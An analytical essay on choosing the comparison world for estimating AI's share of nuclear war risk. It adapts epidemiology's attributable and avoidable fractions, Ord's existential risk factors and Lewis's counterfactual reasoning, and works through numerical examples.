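# Choosing the comparison world when estimating how much of nuclear war risk is due to AI

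## What the AI-attributable share measures

The AI-attributable share of nuclear war risk is the fraction of that risk that would be missing from a comparison world with no artificial intelligence (AI), or with less of it. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war over the next twenty years is 5%. An analyst who thinks the chance would be 3% if nobody had built advanced AI will attribute two of the five percentage points to AI, which is 40% of the risk. Her colleague imagines a world in which AI exists but armed forces do without it, and puts the chance there at 4%. For him the share is 20%. These two people may agree about every missile, computer and commander in the actual world and still differ by a factor of two, because they are comparing that world with different things. (The percentages serve to keep the arithmetic simple. They are not forecasts.)

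### The formula

The imagined world on the other side of the comparison is the baseline. The share is then

S = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

where P₁ is the probability of nuclear war in the actual world over some period, P₀ is the probability of the same event over the same period in the baseline, and S is the AI-attributable share. The difference P₁ − P₀ is the excess risk, in percentage points.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease is due to smoking or drinking. *Expanding attributable fraction applications to outcomes wholly attributable to a risk factor* (Churchill, Angus and colleagues, 2020) takes the probability of disease in the real population, subtracts the probability in an imagined unexposed population, and divides the result by the real population's probability. The paper's example is alcohol. Researchers can observe how often real abstainers fall ill, but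 nobody can observe a second Earth without AI. The method also assumes that the relation between exposure and disease stays the same when exposure changes. This is reasonable for alcohol but much less reasonable for military AI, because general staffs would replace their machine-learning tools if they lost them. They would hire more analysts, write more rule-based software or rely on cruder warning data, and each substitute carries its own risk. P₀ has to include that risk, so two people who both say "no AI" can still have different baselines in mind if they assume different substitutes.

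The event also needs a definition, because "nuclear war" might mean a single weapon used against a ship or an exchange that destroys dozens of cities. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set their threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions of the world within several years at most. AI's share of the risk of any nuclear use could easily differ from its share of the risk of a war above that threshold.

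Because P₁ appears twice in the formula, AI's share of the risk can change while the amount of risk it adds stays the same. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He has since written that the nuclear situation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine is markedly worse than anyone expected when he was working on the book. Suppose that such tension adds two percentage points to the risk both with and without AI. The risks rise from 5% and 3% to 7% and 5%, and AI's share falls from 40% to 29%, although AI still adds two points. If the tension instead multiplies both risks by 1.4, they become 7% and 4.2%, and the share stays at 40%. Whether AI adds to the other dangers or multiplies them is an empirical question that the formula does not settle.

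In the opposite case, AI spreads into more weapons and headquarters while everything else stays the same. Churchill and colleagues handle the equivalent problem in medicine by holding the number of non-attributable cases fixed. If the risk without AI likewise stays at 3% while the share rises from 40% to 50%, total risk must rise from 5% to 6%. AI's contribution then grows by half, from two percentage points to three, which a reader who saw only the two shares would probably not guess. It is therefore safer to report P₁ and P₀ along with S.

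### Hazard and horizon

A probability of nuclear war means little without a period. The hazard is the chance of nuclear war per year, given that none has happened yet, and the horizon is the period over which an analyst adds the risk up. To get from one to the other, divide the period into many short stretches. If the hazard is h per year, the chance of getting through a stretch of length d without war is about 1 − h × d. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, and as the stretches become shorter the product over T years approaches exp(−h × T), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability of war by the end of the period is whatever remains:

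P = 1 − exp(−hazard × years)

A hazard of 0.256% per year gives a 5% probability over twenty years. Multiplying the hazard by the number of years gives 5.1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the hazard and the number of years. At 2% per year over 75 years, multiplication gives an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 78%.

The share also depends on the time horizon. The 5% and 3% in the opening example correspond to yearly hazards of about 0.256% and 0.152%. If those hazards stay constant for 75 years, the two probabilities become 17.5% and 10.8%, and the share falls from 40% to 38%. After a thousand years it would be 15%. AI's effect on the yearly hazard hasn't changed, but over a long enough period war becomes likely in both worlds and the two probabilities converge. An analyst can avoid this effect by computing the share from the yearly hazards, which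 here gives 41% for any horizon.

A constant hazard is a poor simplification for AI, whose effects are likely to grow or change as the technology does. When the hazard varies, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces hazard × years. Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.15% a year throughout, and AI adds nothing for ten years and then doubles it. AI's share of the risk is zero over the first ten years but 33% over twenty, so the same model can give very different shares depending on the period covered.

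Even the risk of ordinary war between great powers, which has a long historical record, is in dispute. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* gives at least a 30% probability to each of two explanations for the peace since 1945. One is that the yearly risk of war never changed and large wars are simply rare. The other is that the risk fell considerably after the Second World War. The record is consistent with both because wars are so irregular in timing and size. There is hardly any record of the risk that AI adds.

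### Ord's risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls things that affect risk in this indirect way existential risk factors. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) paraphrases the book's definition of an existential risk factor as any situation or event that makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, whether or not it could cause the catastrophe by itself.

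In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained how to measure a factor, using the example of war between great powers. He imagined pressing a button that makes such a war certain not to happen this century, and asked how much the total existential risk would fall. The factor's contribution is the difference in risk between its present level and its minimum. Ord guessed that the risk would fall by about a tenth. Since he put the total risk over the century at one in six, the contribution is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. In the notation above, P₁ is 16.7%, P₀ is 15% and S is 10%. The same method can be applied with AI as the factor and nuclear war, instead of existential catastrophe, as the outcome.

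It is unclear what the minimum level of AI would be. Even for great-power war, where the minimum seems obviously to be none, we have to decide which peaceful world to compare with ours. Ord expects risk to fall because a world without such wars would have more international cooperation and would build fewer weapons. But a peace that one state imposed on all the others would also be free of great-power war, and its effect on the remaining risks might be quite different. For climate change, another of his examples, he assumes that the people now fighting it would turn to other problems and that governments would have more goodwill for other issues. His minimum is therefore a whole imagined century, including what people do with the time and money they save.

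A minimum is harder to define for AI, because "no AI" has no agreed meaning. Maas and colleagues point out that armies have used homing torpedoes since the Second World War, and that dozens of countries have for years protected their ships with guns that fire at incoming missiles autonomously. The minimum may or may not exclude these systems. If it excludes only machine learning, it could do so everywhere, including in hospitals and search engines, or only in military headquarters. If the minimum is the lowest level that governments could still bring about, it is far above zero, because companies, armies and the public in many countries already have the technology. Each of these definitions gives a different P₀, so choosing a minimum means choosing a baseline.

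Ord's method has a clear advantage over a list that gives each danger its own row. *The Precipice* contains such a list, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and about one in ten from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether the AI row covers systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. A nuclear war that starts with a faulty AI warning could go in either row, in both, or in neither. The AI-attributable share avoids this problem by keeping nuclear war as the outcome and varying only the AI.

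### Routes and baselines

A route is a causal chain that ends in nuclear war. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI in, around or directed against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely, but four broader routes are enough for choosing a baseline. First, an AI tool may falsely report an incoming attack, or a fabricated recording may convince a leader that one is coming. Second, a conventional war may escalate because autonomous weapons and planning software act too fast for officials to stop it. Third, AI that finds missile submarines or mobile launchers in sensor data may threaten retaliatory forces, the weapons meant to survive a first strike, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to fire early. Fourth, rivalry over AI itself may lead to war if a state attacks a competitor's data centres to keep it from gaining a decisive lead. AI may also lower the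 risk. Better sensing can expose a false alarm before anyone acts on it, image analysis can help inspectors verify an arms treaty, and quick, accurate translation can help leaders who are trying to defuse a crisis.

Four baselines cover most of what people mean by the risk "due to AI". The first is a world without advanced AI, which has older rule-based automation but no machine-learning systems of the kind behind today's frontier models and military tools. The second is a world of slower progress, where the same systems arrive years later. The third is a world without military AI, where companies and private citizens use the technology as they do now but armed forces do not. The fourth is a world where AI is much as it is today but lacks a particular capability, such as tracking submarines.

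These worlds remove different routes to nuclear war. If armed forces give up AI, the danger from submarine tracking largely goes away, but anyone can still use AI to fabricate a recording of a president, and two governments can still fight over who leads in civilian AI. Removing more AI does not always remove more risk. A world without any advanced AI also loses the improvements AI brings to treaty verification and translation, so its P₀ could be higher than in a world where only the military lacks AI.

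### Shares below zero and sums above 100%

The share is negative when the baseline is more dangerous than the actual world. If P₁ is 5% and P₀ is 6%, S is −20%, so the risk would be a fifth higher without AI. Ord calls something that lowers risk a security factor, and AI could be a security factor against some baselines and a risk factor against others. Positive and negative shares are not on the same scale, because a share cannot exceed 100% but has no lower limit. If AI doubles the risk, the share is 50%, and if AI halves the risk, the share is −100%. The protective effect therefore looks twice as large as the harmful one, even though both change the risk by a factor of two.

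A share near zero can also result from opposing effects that cancel out. AI might add three points of risk by exposing submarines and remove three by catching false alarms. S measures only the net effect, so it would be zero, even though a government that could prohibit the first use and keep the second would lower the risk by three points.

Shares for several causes need not add up to 100%, because most wars need more than one cause. In the earlier example, AI accounts for two points of a 5% risk. Suppose those two points also depend on hostility between the great powers, as do another two points that have nothing to do with AI. Removing AI would then cut the risk by 40%, and removing the hostility would cut it by 80%. These shares add up to 120% because both include the wars that need AI and hostility together, which removing either one would prevent. Ord makes the same point about his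 risk factors in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying they "don't have to add to one". Each share measures the effect of removing one cause while leaving the others in place. Once the hostility is gone, removing AI as well achieves nothing in this example, because the remaining point of risk never depended on AI.

A large share may provide little information, as is the case for nuclear weapons themselves. Without them the risk of nuclear war is zero, so their share is 100% regardless of any other causes. Churchill and colleagues call a disease wholly attributable if it cannot occur without a particular cause. Their example is alcoholic psychosis, and they show that its attributable fraction remains at 100% even if people drink less and fewer of them fall ill. Similarly, a treaty that halved arsenals might make war much less likely, but the weapons' share would still be 100%.

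The shares of different causes can also add up to less than 100%. If either of two faulty warning systems would be enough to start a given war, removing one would not prevent the war, because the other would still start it. Each system therefore has a share of zero, even though together they made the war certain. A ministry that divided its budget among causes in proportion to their shares would spend nothing on either system.

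## Deciding what the estimate is for

An analyst has to choose a baseline before looking for numbers, and the right one depends on how the estimate will be used. A historian may want to know how much more dangerous AI has made the nuclear age. A defence minister may want to know whether to sign a ban on AI in missile warning centres. Both would probably call the result "the share of nuclear war risk due to AI", but the historian needs a baseline in which AI never arrived, while the minister needs one in which AI is everywhere except in the warning centres.

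Public health researchers have worked on the same choice for decades. In *The World Health Report 2002*, the World Health Organization (WHO) treats "compared to what?" as one of the first questions to ask about any risk, and it uses two baselines. When it ranks smoking, dirty water and other dangers by size, the baseline is a population with the safest possible exposure to each. When it judges which health measures are worth their cost, the baseline is a population without those measures. A later study, *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene*, sets its safe level as close as the data allow to the indicators of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so that its results bear on targets governments have already adopted.

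### Four levels of exposure

Murray and Lopez (1999), in *On the comparable quantification of health risks*, named the main options. They were writing about the Global Burden of Disease study, a continuing effort to measure death and illness worldwide and trace them to their causes. Its early assessments of ten risk factors had used different methods and baselines, which made the results hard to compare. Murray and Lopez distinguished four levels to which one might imagine exposure falling, using tobacco and alcohol as examples.

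The theoretical minimum is the exposure that would give a population the lowest risk, whether or not it is achievable. For tobacco, this means nobody smokes. In *Comparative Quantification of Mortality and Burden of Disease Attributable to Selected Major Risk Factors*, Ezzati, Vander Hoorn and colleagues also use zero for alcohol, although they add that the safest level may be above zero for some groups and some diseases.

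The plausible minimum is the lowest exposure one can imagine a real society reaching. One person might imagine a country where 2% of adults smoke and most drinkers stop after a glass or two, while another might imagine 5% and three glasses, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

The feasible minimum is a level that some population has already reached. Lhachimi, Nusselder and colleagues (2016), in *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries*, constructed one for smoking, alcohol and body weight. For each age and sex, they found the country with the best habits, then combined these real groups into a hypothetical "best-practice" population. For alcohol, good habits meant drinking less than 20 grams a day. They left the proportion of abstainers unchanged because they thought it unethical for a policy to encourage abstainers to drink. They calculated that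 if smoking everywhere matched the best-practice population, about 607,000 deaths would be delayed past the ten years they modelled.

The cost-effective minimum is the exposure that would remain if governments took every available measure that is worth its cost. For tobacco and alcohol, those measures might include higher taxes and limits on advertising. This level depends on prices and on how much a society will pay for a year of healthy life, so it can change even if smoking stays just as harmful.

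The choice of level can change an estimate by a large factor. Ogbo, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, studied why most Nigerian mothers give babies under six months something other than breast milk. They considered four risk factors: little schooling, few antenatal visits, birth at home and birth without a health professional. From the same data, they estimated that removing all four completely would prevent 52.8% of cases, while changes of the size that community programmes and trends in schooling could achieve would prevent 10.5%. The uncertainty interval around the lower figure includes zero.

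Murray and Lopez recommended the plausible minimum, but the Global Burden of Disease studies have used the theoretical minimum. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* (Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues, 2016) reports that every round up to its own had done so. The 2023 round still does, for 88 risk factors, according to *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland*. The main reason is consistency. Ezzati and colleagues wanted a level they could define the same way for every risk, so that differences between results would reflect the risks and not how ambitious the people setting the baselines were. The WHO likewise wanted to avoid "shifting goal posts".

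This consistency has a drawback. The WHO concedes that reductions of 10%, 20% or 30% are often more relevant to policy than complete removal, and easier to estimate, because researchers tend to know least about the effects of very low exposure. The same is true of AI, probably to a greater degree, because we know something about armed forces that use a little less AI than others but far less about what a world without any would look like in 2040.

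As with alcohol, but not tobacco, the safest level of AI use may not be zero. *Alcohol use and burden for 195 countries and territories, 1990–2016* criticizes earlier studies that assumed zero was the safest amount of drinking, and argues that researchers have to estimate that amount from evidence. Since some uses of AI may lower the risk of nuclear war, the safest world might be one with only those uses. "No AI" and "the theoretical minimum" would then be different worlds with different values of P₀. An analyst who wants to know how AI as a whole has affected the risk should use "no AI", even if it isn't the safest world imaginable.

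An analyst has to decide both what to reduce and how far to reduce it. The four baselines for AI (no advanced AI, slower progress, no military AI and AI without a particular capability) are options for the first decision, and Murray and Lopez's levels are options for the second. For example, "no military AI" could mean that no armed force anywhere uses any AI, or that armed forces give up as much as a realistic treaty could make them give up. The second version will usually produce a smaller estimate of AI's share of the risk.

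### Attributable and avoidable risk

Murray and Lopez also distinguished attributable from avoidable burden, which matters a great deal for a technology already in use. The attributable burden of smoking is the disease people would not have today if past smoking had been different. The avoidable burden is the future disease they would escape if smoking changed from now on. The two differ because, as Lhachimi and colleagues point out, a policy can turn a smoker into a former smoker but not into someone who never smoked. How long the difference lasts depends on the disease. According to the evidence the WHO used, people who quit lose almost all of their excess risk of heart and circulatory disease within ten years, and most of their excess risk of cancer. The WHO assumed that the risk of injury disappears as soon as the exposure ends.

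Nuclear war has no current burden to divide up, since the whole risk lies in the future. But the distinction still holds if we ask when the two worlds part. For the attributable share they part in the past, before advanced AI spread. For the avoidable share they are identical until today, and then somebody makes a specified change. Write P₂ for the probability of nuclear war after that change. The avoidable share is

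A = (P₁ − P₂) / P₁

In the earlier example, AI raises the risk over the next twenty years from 3% to 5%. Suppose the two extra points build up evenly, at a tenth of a point per year, and all governments agree today to give up advanced AI. If they need five years to do it and a third of the extra danger persists afterwards, the agreement prevents nothing in the first five years. Over the other fifteen, it removes two thirds of 1.5 points, or one point. P₂ is therefore 4%, and the avoidable share is 20%, compared with an attributable share of 40%.

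Some danger would persist because a ban cannot restore the world of 2010. People would keep downloaded models, and engineers would remember how to build new ones. A government that had built extra missile launchers because it feared AI would find its submarines would probably keep them. Other effects would end at once. If an AI tool in a warning centre produces false alarms, the danger ends when staff switch the tool off, much as the WHO assumed for injuries. An analyst should therefore consider separately how quickly the risk from each route would fall.

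The avoidable share can also exceed the attributable share, if exposure is growing and the attributable share refers to the present. For example, AI might account for a tenth of this year's hazard and half of the hazard fifteen years from now. A change that began today could then avoid much more than a tenth of the risk over twenty years, because it would also prevent future increases in the hazard from AI. *Comparative quantification of health risks* (Murray et al., 2003) extended the original scheme to deal with such cases. It proposed treating exposure and harm as streams over time, and comparing the actual stream with several alternatives instead of a single unexposed population.

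Most public health work estimates attributable burden, even though *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* calls avoidable burden "arguably more relevant" to setting priorities. The paper gives two reasons for this. Estimating avoidable burden requires a full set of scenarios for future health, which are hard to make, and the two quantities probably rise and fall together. Neither reason is very persuasive for AI and nuclear war. Every estimate of nuclear risk is a forecast, so the analyst needs scenarios of the future in any case. And because AI changes every few months, there is little reason to expect its past effects and its preventable future effects to be of similar size.

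### Which baseline answers which question

The table pairs four common questions with the baselines needed to answer them. The last column gives the level of reduction that usually fits, although an analyst may have a good reason to choose another.

| Question | Baseline | When the worlds part | How much to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is AI's role in nuclear war risk? | No advanced AI | In the past, before the technology spread | All of it |
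| Should governments slow AI down? | Slower progress | Today | As many years of delay as governments could achieve |
| Should armed forces do without AI? | No military AI | Today | As much as a treaty or national orders could enforce |
| Which capability should governments restrict? | AI without one capability, repeated for each candidate | Today | The same degree for every candidate |

Only the question about AI's overall role calls for an attributable share. The other three concern decisions that somebody could still make, so they call for avoidable shares. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who reads that AI accounts for 40% of the risk may conclude that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by 40%. But the same systems would still arrive later, so the delay might prevent a tenth of the risk or none of it. It might even increase the risk if only the more cautious countries slowed down.

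The opposite mistake is to infer from a weak remedy that the cause is small. Suppose a proposed ban on military AI would exempt most of what armies use and lower the risk from 5% to 4.8%. The avoidable share is then 4%. This is a good reason to doubt the ban, but very weak evidence of how dangerous military AI is.

When an estimate has several readers with different questions, as many do, the analyst should give each question its own baseline and report the results side by side. Averaging the results would be worse than choosing one. If AI's share is 40% against a world without advanced AI and 20% against a world without military AI, the 30% average is not AI's share against either world. An analyst who only wants a figure for a lecture or an overview, with no particular decision in mind, is asking how large AI's role is, and should say so.

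### Does somebody have to be able to remove AI?

Some epidemiologists would reject the question about AI's overall role because they think a comparison with an imagined world means little unless we can say what intervention would produce that world. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made this argument about obesity in 2008. Researchers often compare the death rates of heavy and slim people and attribute the difference to weight. But a heavy person could reach a body mass index of 20 through exercise, liposuction or other means, and these could affect how long she lives differently, even though her final weight is the same. Unless researchers specify which method they assume, Hernán and Taubman write, what would happen to her at that weight is "too vague a concept" to support a causal claim. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl 2018) describes a consequence of this view, which is that people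 should stop talking about the medical costs of obesity and talk instead about soda consumption or lifestyle, which somebody can change. In 2016, Hernán asked for interventions to be defined well enough that no important vagueness remains.

The argument applies fairly strongly to AI, because AI could be missing from the world for very different reasons. Researchers might never have found a way to train large neural networks, the great powers might have signed a treaty that bans advanced AI and lets them inspect each other's data centres, or a war in East Asia might have destroyed the factories that make the chips. Governments that can agree on such inspections are probably less likely to fight each other, while those that have just fought a war are probably more likely to fight again. If the risk in the actual world is 5%, and in these three worlds it is 3%, 2% and 8%, AI's share is 40%,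 60% or −60%. The estimate therefore depends on why AI is absent, which an analyst who writes only "no AI" has not specified.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, think that the demand for interventions goes too far. It would prevent researchers from treating high blood pressure, high cholesterol or an inherited BRCA1 mutation as causes of disease, although epidemiology has done so with great success. A cause can be real and large even if nobody can remove it. Nobody can remove a BRCA1 mutation from a woman's cells before her birth, but it still raises her risk of breast cancer. She has good reason to want to know by how much, since she can then have more frequent scans or preventive surgery.

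Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues, who defend the demand, argue in a letter that an intervention only has to be well defined, and that nobody ever required it to be humanly possible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce respond in their *Authors' Reply* (2016) that, in practice, much of the teaching and theory in this field sticks to feasible interventions. They also complain that the demand's supporters have never made clear what an intervention is, or what makes one well defined.

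Being precise and being achievable are separate requirements for a baseline. Hernán and Taubman are right that the analyst must say how the world came to lack AI, but it doesn't follow that anyone must be able to bring this about. For example, "Researchers never found a way to train large neural networks, and nothing else about world politics changed before 2012" is reasonably precise, even though it is impossible to achieve. Governments could achieve the baseline "Governments adopt responsible AI policies", but it is so vague that it could describe almost anything.

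Knowing the size of a cause is also useful when nobody can remove it. Ezzati and colleagues distinguish assessing a risk from analysing an intervention. To assess a risk, they compare health under different levels of exposure, whether or not existing measures could achieve those levels, partly to find out where people should develop new measures. Governments could not uninvent AI, but if they learned that it accounted for 40% of nuclear war risk, they would have a better idea of how much effort to put into giving leaders more time to decide, protecting submarines better or adding a second source of warning data. Feasibility does matter when governments are deciding whether to adopt a particular policy, because comparing the policy with a baseline that no policy could produce would not show its effect.

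### Testing a baseline

Before an analyst spends time on probabilities, she can put a candidate baseline through four tests.

The baseline should fit the question the estimate is meant to answer. Ezzati and colleagues describe estimates of occupational injuries where it did not. The estimates relied on registries that aim to record every injury at work, avoidable or not, which implied a comparison with a world in which nobody works. A factory inspector wants to know how many injuries safer factories would prevent. Similarly, counting every crisis in which an officer used an AI tool compares the actual world with one in which officers have nothing in place of such tools. That count includes some crises that would have happened anyway.

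Two analysts who read the description should imagine the same world. An easy way to check is to have each of them independently answer a dozen factual questions about the baseline. Do ships still have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles? Can a teenager still fabricate a video of a president? Do intelligence agencies hire more people to look at satellite images? Has China's economy grown as fast? Wherever the answers differ, the description needs another sentence, unless the difference would hardly affect the risk of nuclear war.

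Among baselines that answer the question equally well, the one closest to actual experience is usually the best choice, because there is more evidence to check it against. Nobody can observe a baseline directly, but some imagined worlds resemble things that people have observed. Armed forces in a world without military AI would have something in common with those of fifteen years ago, and with those that still use little AI. A world in which nobody invented the digital computer would differ from ours in so many ways since the 1940s that hardly any evidence could correct a guess about its nuclear risk.

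The last test, for anyone comparing AI with another cause, is whether both are measured in the same way. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether AI or the collapse of nuclear arms control contributes more to the risk of nuclear war. Its analyst estimates that the risk is 5% in the actual world and would be 3% without advanced AI, so she gives AI a share of 40%. For arms control, she considers only the revival of a single treaty limiting long-range warheads, which would lower the risk to 4%, a share of 20%. She reports that AI matters twice as much, but she has compared removing all advanced AI with reversing only part of the collapse of arms control.

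But she has removed AI fully and arms-control collapse only in part. Suppose that reviving the whole system of treaties and inspections would lower the risk to 2.5%. Arms-control collapse then has a share of 50%, compared with 40% for AI. She could also compare two partial changes. If keeping AI out of nuclear command and warning systems would lower the risk to 4.5%, AI's share is 10%, compared with 20% for the single treaty. Arms control has the larger share in both of these fairer comparisons.

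A fair comparison takes some care, because there is no obvious level of arms control that would count as fully removing its collapse. Epidemiologists have met this problem with fruit and vegetables, where the danger comes from eating too little. Rodgers, Ezzati and colleagues (2004), in *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, based the ideal diet partly on populations that eat a lot of both, such as the Greeks. The foundation's analyst could similarly take as her ideal the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals under treaties with on-site inspections. She would have to bring back the treaties without that decade's political goodwill. Otherwise she would credit arms control with the effects of the end of the Cold War, while her world without AI would still have all of today's hostility.

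## Comparing with a world that has no advanced AI

Estimating AI's overall contribution to nuclear war risk requires a baseline world with no advanced AI. To describe that world, an analyst has to decide which machines count as AI, when its history diverges from ours, and what people there do instead of using AI. Each decision can change P₀.

### Where older automation ends

Computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack long before anyone trained them on data. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet missile strike on its way. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no missiles. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite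 system reported one American missile in flight and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Neither system used machine learning. Both followed rules that programmers had written, so a world without advanced AI would also have errors of this kind. Citing the two incidents as evidence of the risk AI adds therefore counts a danger that belongs in P₀. Suppose that false alarms of all kinds account for 1 percentage point of a 5% risk, and that 0.7 points would remain without machine learning. AI then adds 0.3 points through false alarms, or 6% of the total risk. An analyst who attributed all the false alarms to AI would put that share at 20%.

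The same caution applies to launch decisions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that a state losing ground might let AI decide when to fire. They cite as a precedent the "dead hand", a Soviet system from the 1980s for sending launch orders even if an American strike had killed the leadership. But the precedent applies equally to a world without advanced AI, where a frightened government could build a similar system from ordinary software. AI's share of the risk should include only the risk from extra delegation that occurs because leaders trust a trained system with a decision they would never have left to a written rule.

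An analyst can draw a workable line between systems whose rules people wrote and systems that learned their rules from data. Spam filters and the small neural networks that banks used in the 1990s to read cheques are borderline cases because they also learned from data, but how they are classified doesn't affect nuclear war risk. Systems that combine both kinds matter more. For example, a modern radar may track objects with conventional mathematics and use a trained classifier to tell warheads from debris. The analyst should remove only the classifier and ask what engineers would have used instead.

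### The date of departure

The philosopher David Lewis gave a simple method for imagining how things might have been. It keeps the actual past until shortly before some moment, makes the smallest change that brings about the supposition, and then lets events continue under the ordinary laws of nature. Lewis (1979) points out in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that the method works only for suppositions about a particular time. It doesn't work for "If kangaroos had no tails", because there is no moment at which to make the change. "If there were no advanced AI" has the same problem unless someone adds a date.

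Three dates are worth considering.

| The histories part | What is missing afterwards | What stays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1956, when AI research became a field of its own | All AI, including early neural networks and programs that imitate experts' rules | Ordinary software, including the kind behind the alarms of 1979 and 1983 | Seventy years to reconstruct, including most of the Cold War |
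| In 2012, just before deep learning took off | Modern image recognition, large language models and the military tools built on either | Rule-based automation and small neural networks | Fourteen years in which relations between the United States and China got much worse |
| In late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT | Later language models and the agents built on them | Image recognition in military intelligence, and the first American controls on AI chips | A good deal of military AI and some of the rivalry over AI remain |

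(Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Large language models existed before 2022, so in the last of these worlds they remain much as they were that autumn.)

An early date removes more AI but makes the comparison world harder to know. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, explains why historians prefer short chains of events. If every step is 90% likely given the steps before it, a four-step story has a 66% chance of being right and a ten-step story has a 35% chance. P₀ averages over all the ways the comparison world's history might go, so an analyst doesn't need any one story to be right. But a longer history can go in more ways, and she has less evidence about how often each ends in war.

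The best date for estimating AI's overall role is usually 2012. It removes everything that counts as advanced AI in this kind of estimate, whereas the 2022 date leaves in place the software that already finds vehicles in drone footage. The 1956 date would require rewriting the Cold War for little gain, since AI had hardly any influence on nuclear forces before 2012. The 2022 date is a useful check. If AI's share of the risk is 40% with the 2012 date and 35% with the 2022 date, most of that share comes from language models and what people have built on them, and the analyst can base most of her estimate on a few recent years. A world in which AI stays frozen at today's level is instead an extreme case of slower progress.

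### Keeping AI from arriving anyway

Political scientists have their own version of Lewis's smallest change, the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. It is one of six criteria that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) for judging claims about what might have been. Levy's favourite example is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The plot depended on so many accidents that it was more likely to fail than to succeed, so a world in which he survives needs very little rewriting. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor choice of counterfactual, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could say whether democracy itself prevented the Cold War.

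The 2012 departure is probably less like the archduke's survival than it first appears. That autumn, a neural network built by three researchers in Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction as a result. A programming error could have made them lose, but other groups were training similar networks, the graphics chips were on sale, and large collections of labelled images were available to everyone. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, on the attack at Pleiku that preceded escalation in Vietnam. "Pleikus are like streetcars", Bundy said, meaning that another would come along soon. The same was probably true of breakthroughs in deep learning. If the Toronto team had lost, somebody else would have won a year or two later, and the result would be a world of slower progress.

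To imagine a world that never develops advanced AI, the analyst needs a lasting obstacle. She might suppose that making neural networks larger than they were in 2012 doesn't improve them. This is a larger change than a small accident, because it permanently alters how learning algorithms behave everywhere. Levy would class it as a "miracle" counterfactual, in which the historian doesn't have to explain how the imagined world could have developed from the real one.

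So the world without advanced AI breaks the minimal-rewrite rule, at least in its strict form. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, finds many of the criteria that social scientists have proposed too restrictive and wants the method to fit the purpose. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that if an outcome would have been different without some cause, then the cause helps explain the outcome, however far-fetched its absence may be. Virmajoki accepts the rule mainly as practical advice, because a far-fetched world may resemble nothing that anyone has observed. That seems right here. An analyst who wants to know how large a cause AI is may use a far-fetched world, but her estimate will have a wider range of uncertainty.

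The analyst should also remove AI with a change that alters as little else as possible. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The likeliest reason for having no oatmeal is that he hadn't been shopping, in which case there would have been no bread either. But to learn what difference the oatmeal makes, we have to remove it and leave the bread, or we would be measuring the effect of not shopping. Similarly, a war that destroyed the chip factories may be a likelier reason for AI's absence than a limit on neural networks, but the limit makes the better baseline because it doesn't also add a war.

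### Rivalry over chips and Taiwan

The relationship between the United States and China is the hardest part of the comparison world to fill in. Both governments want to lead in AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Without AI, the two countries might get on better, or they might quarrel about something else.

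Lewis's work shows that we shouldn't choose the comparison world by its overall similarity to ours, so similarity alone can't justify keeping the rivalry as it is. Critics had tested his theory on the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." If the button was connected and working, the sentence ought to be true. But Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* describes a world where a tiny miracle in the wire stops the signal, after which Nixon changes his mind and life goes on. That world is far more like ours than a world in ruins is, so a theory based on overall similarity would make the sentence false.

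Lewis answered by ranking what counts toward similarity between worlds. The most important criterion is avoiding large and widespread violations of natural law. The second is matching actual history perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts has little or no weight, even when the facts matter greatly to us. In the world where the signal dies in the wire, later history resembles ours only approximately, because Nixon remembers pressing the button, so that resemblance counts for almost nothing. A perfect match would require further miracles to remove every trace of what he did.

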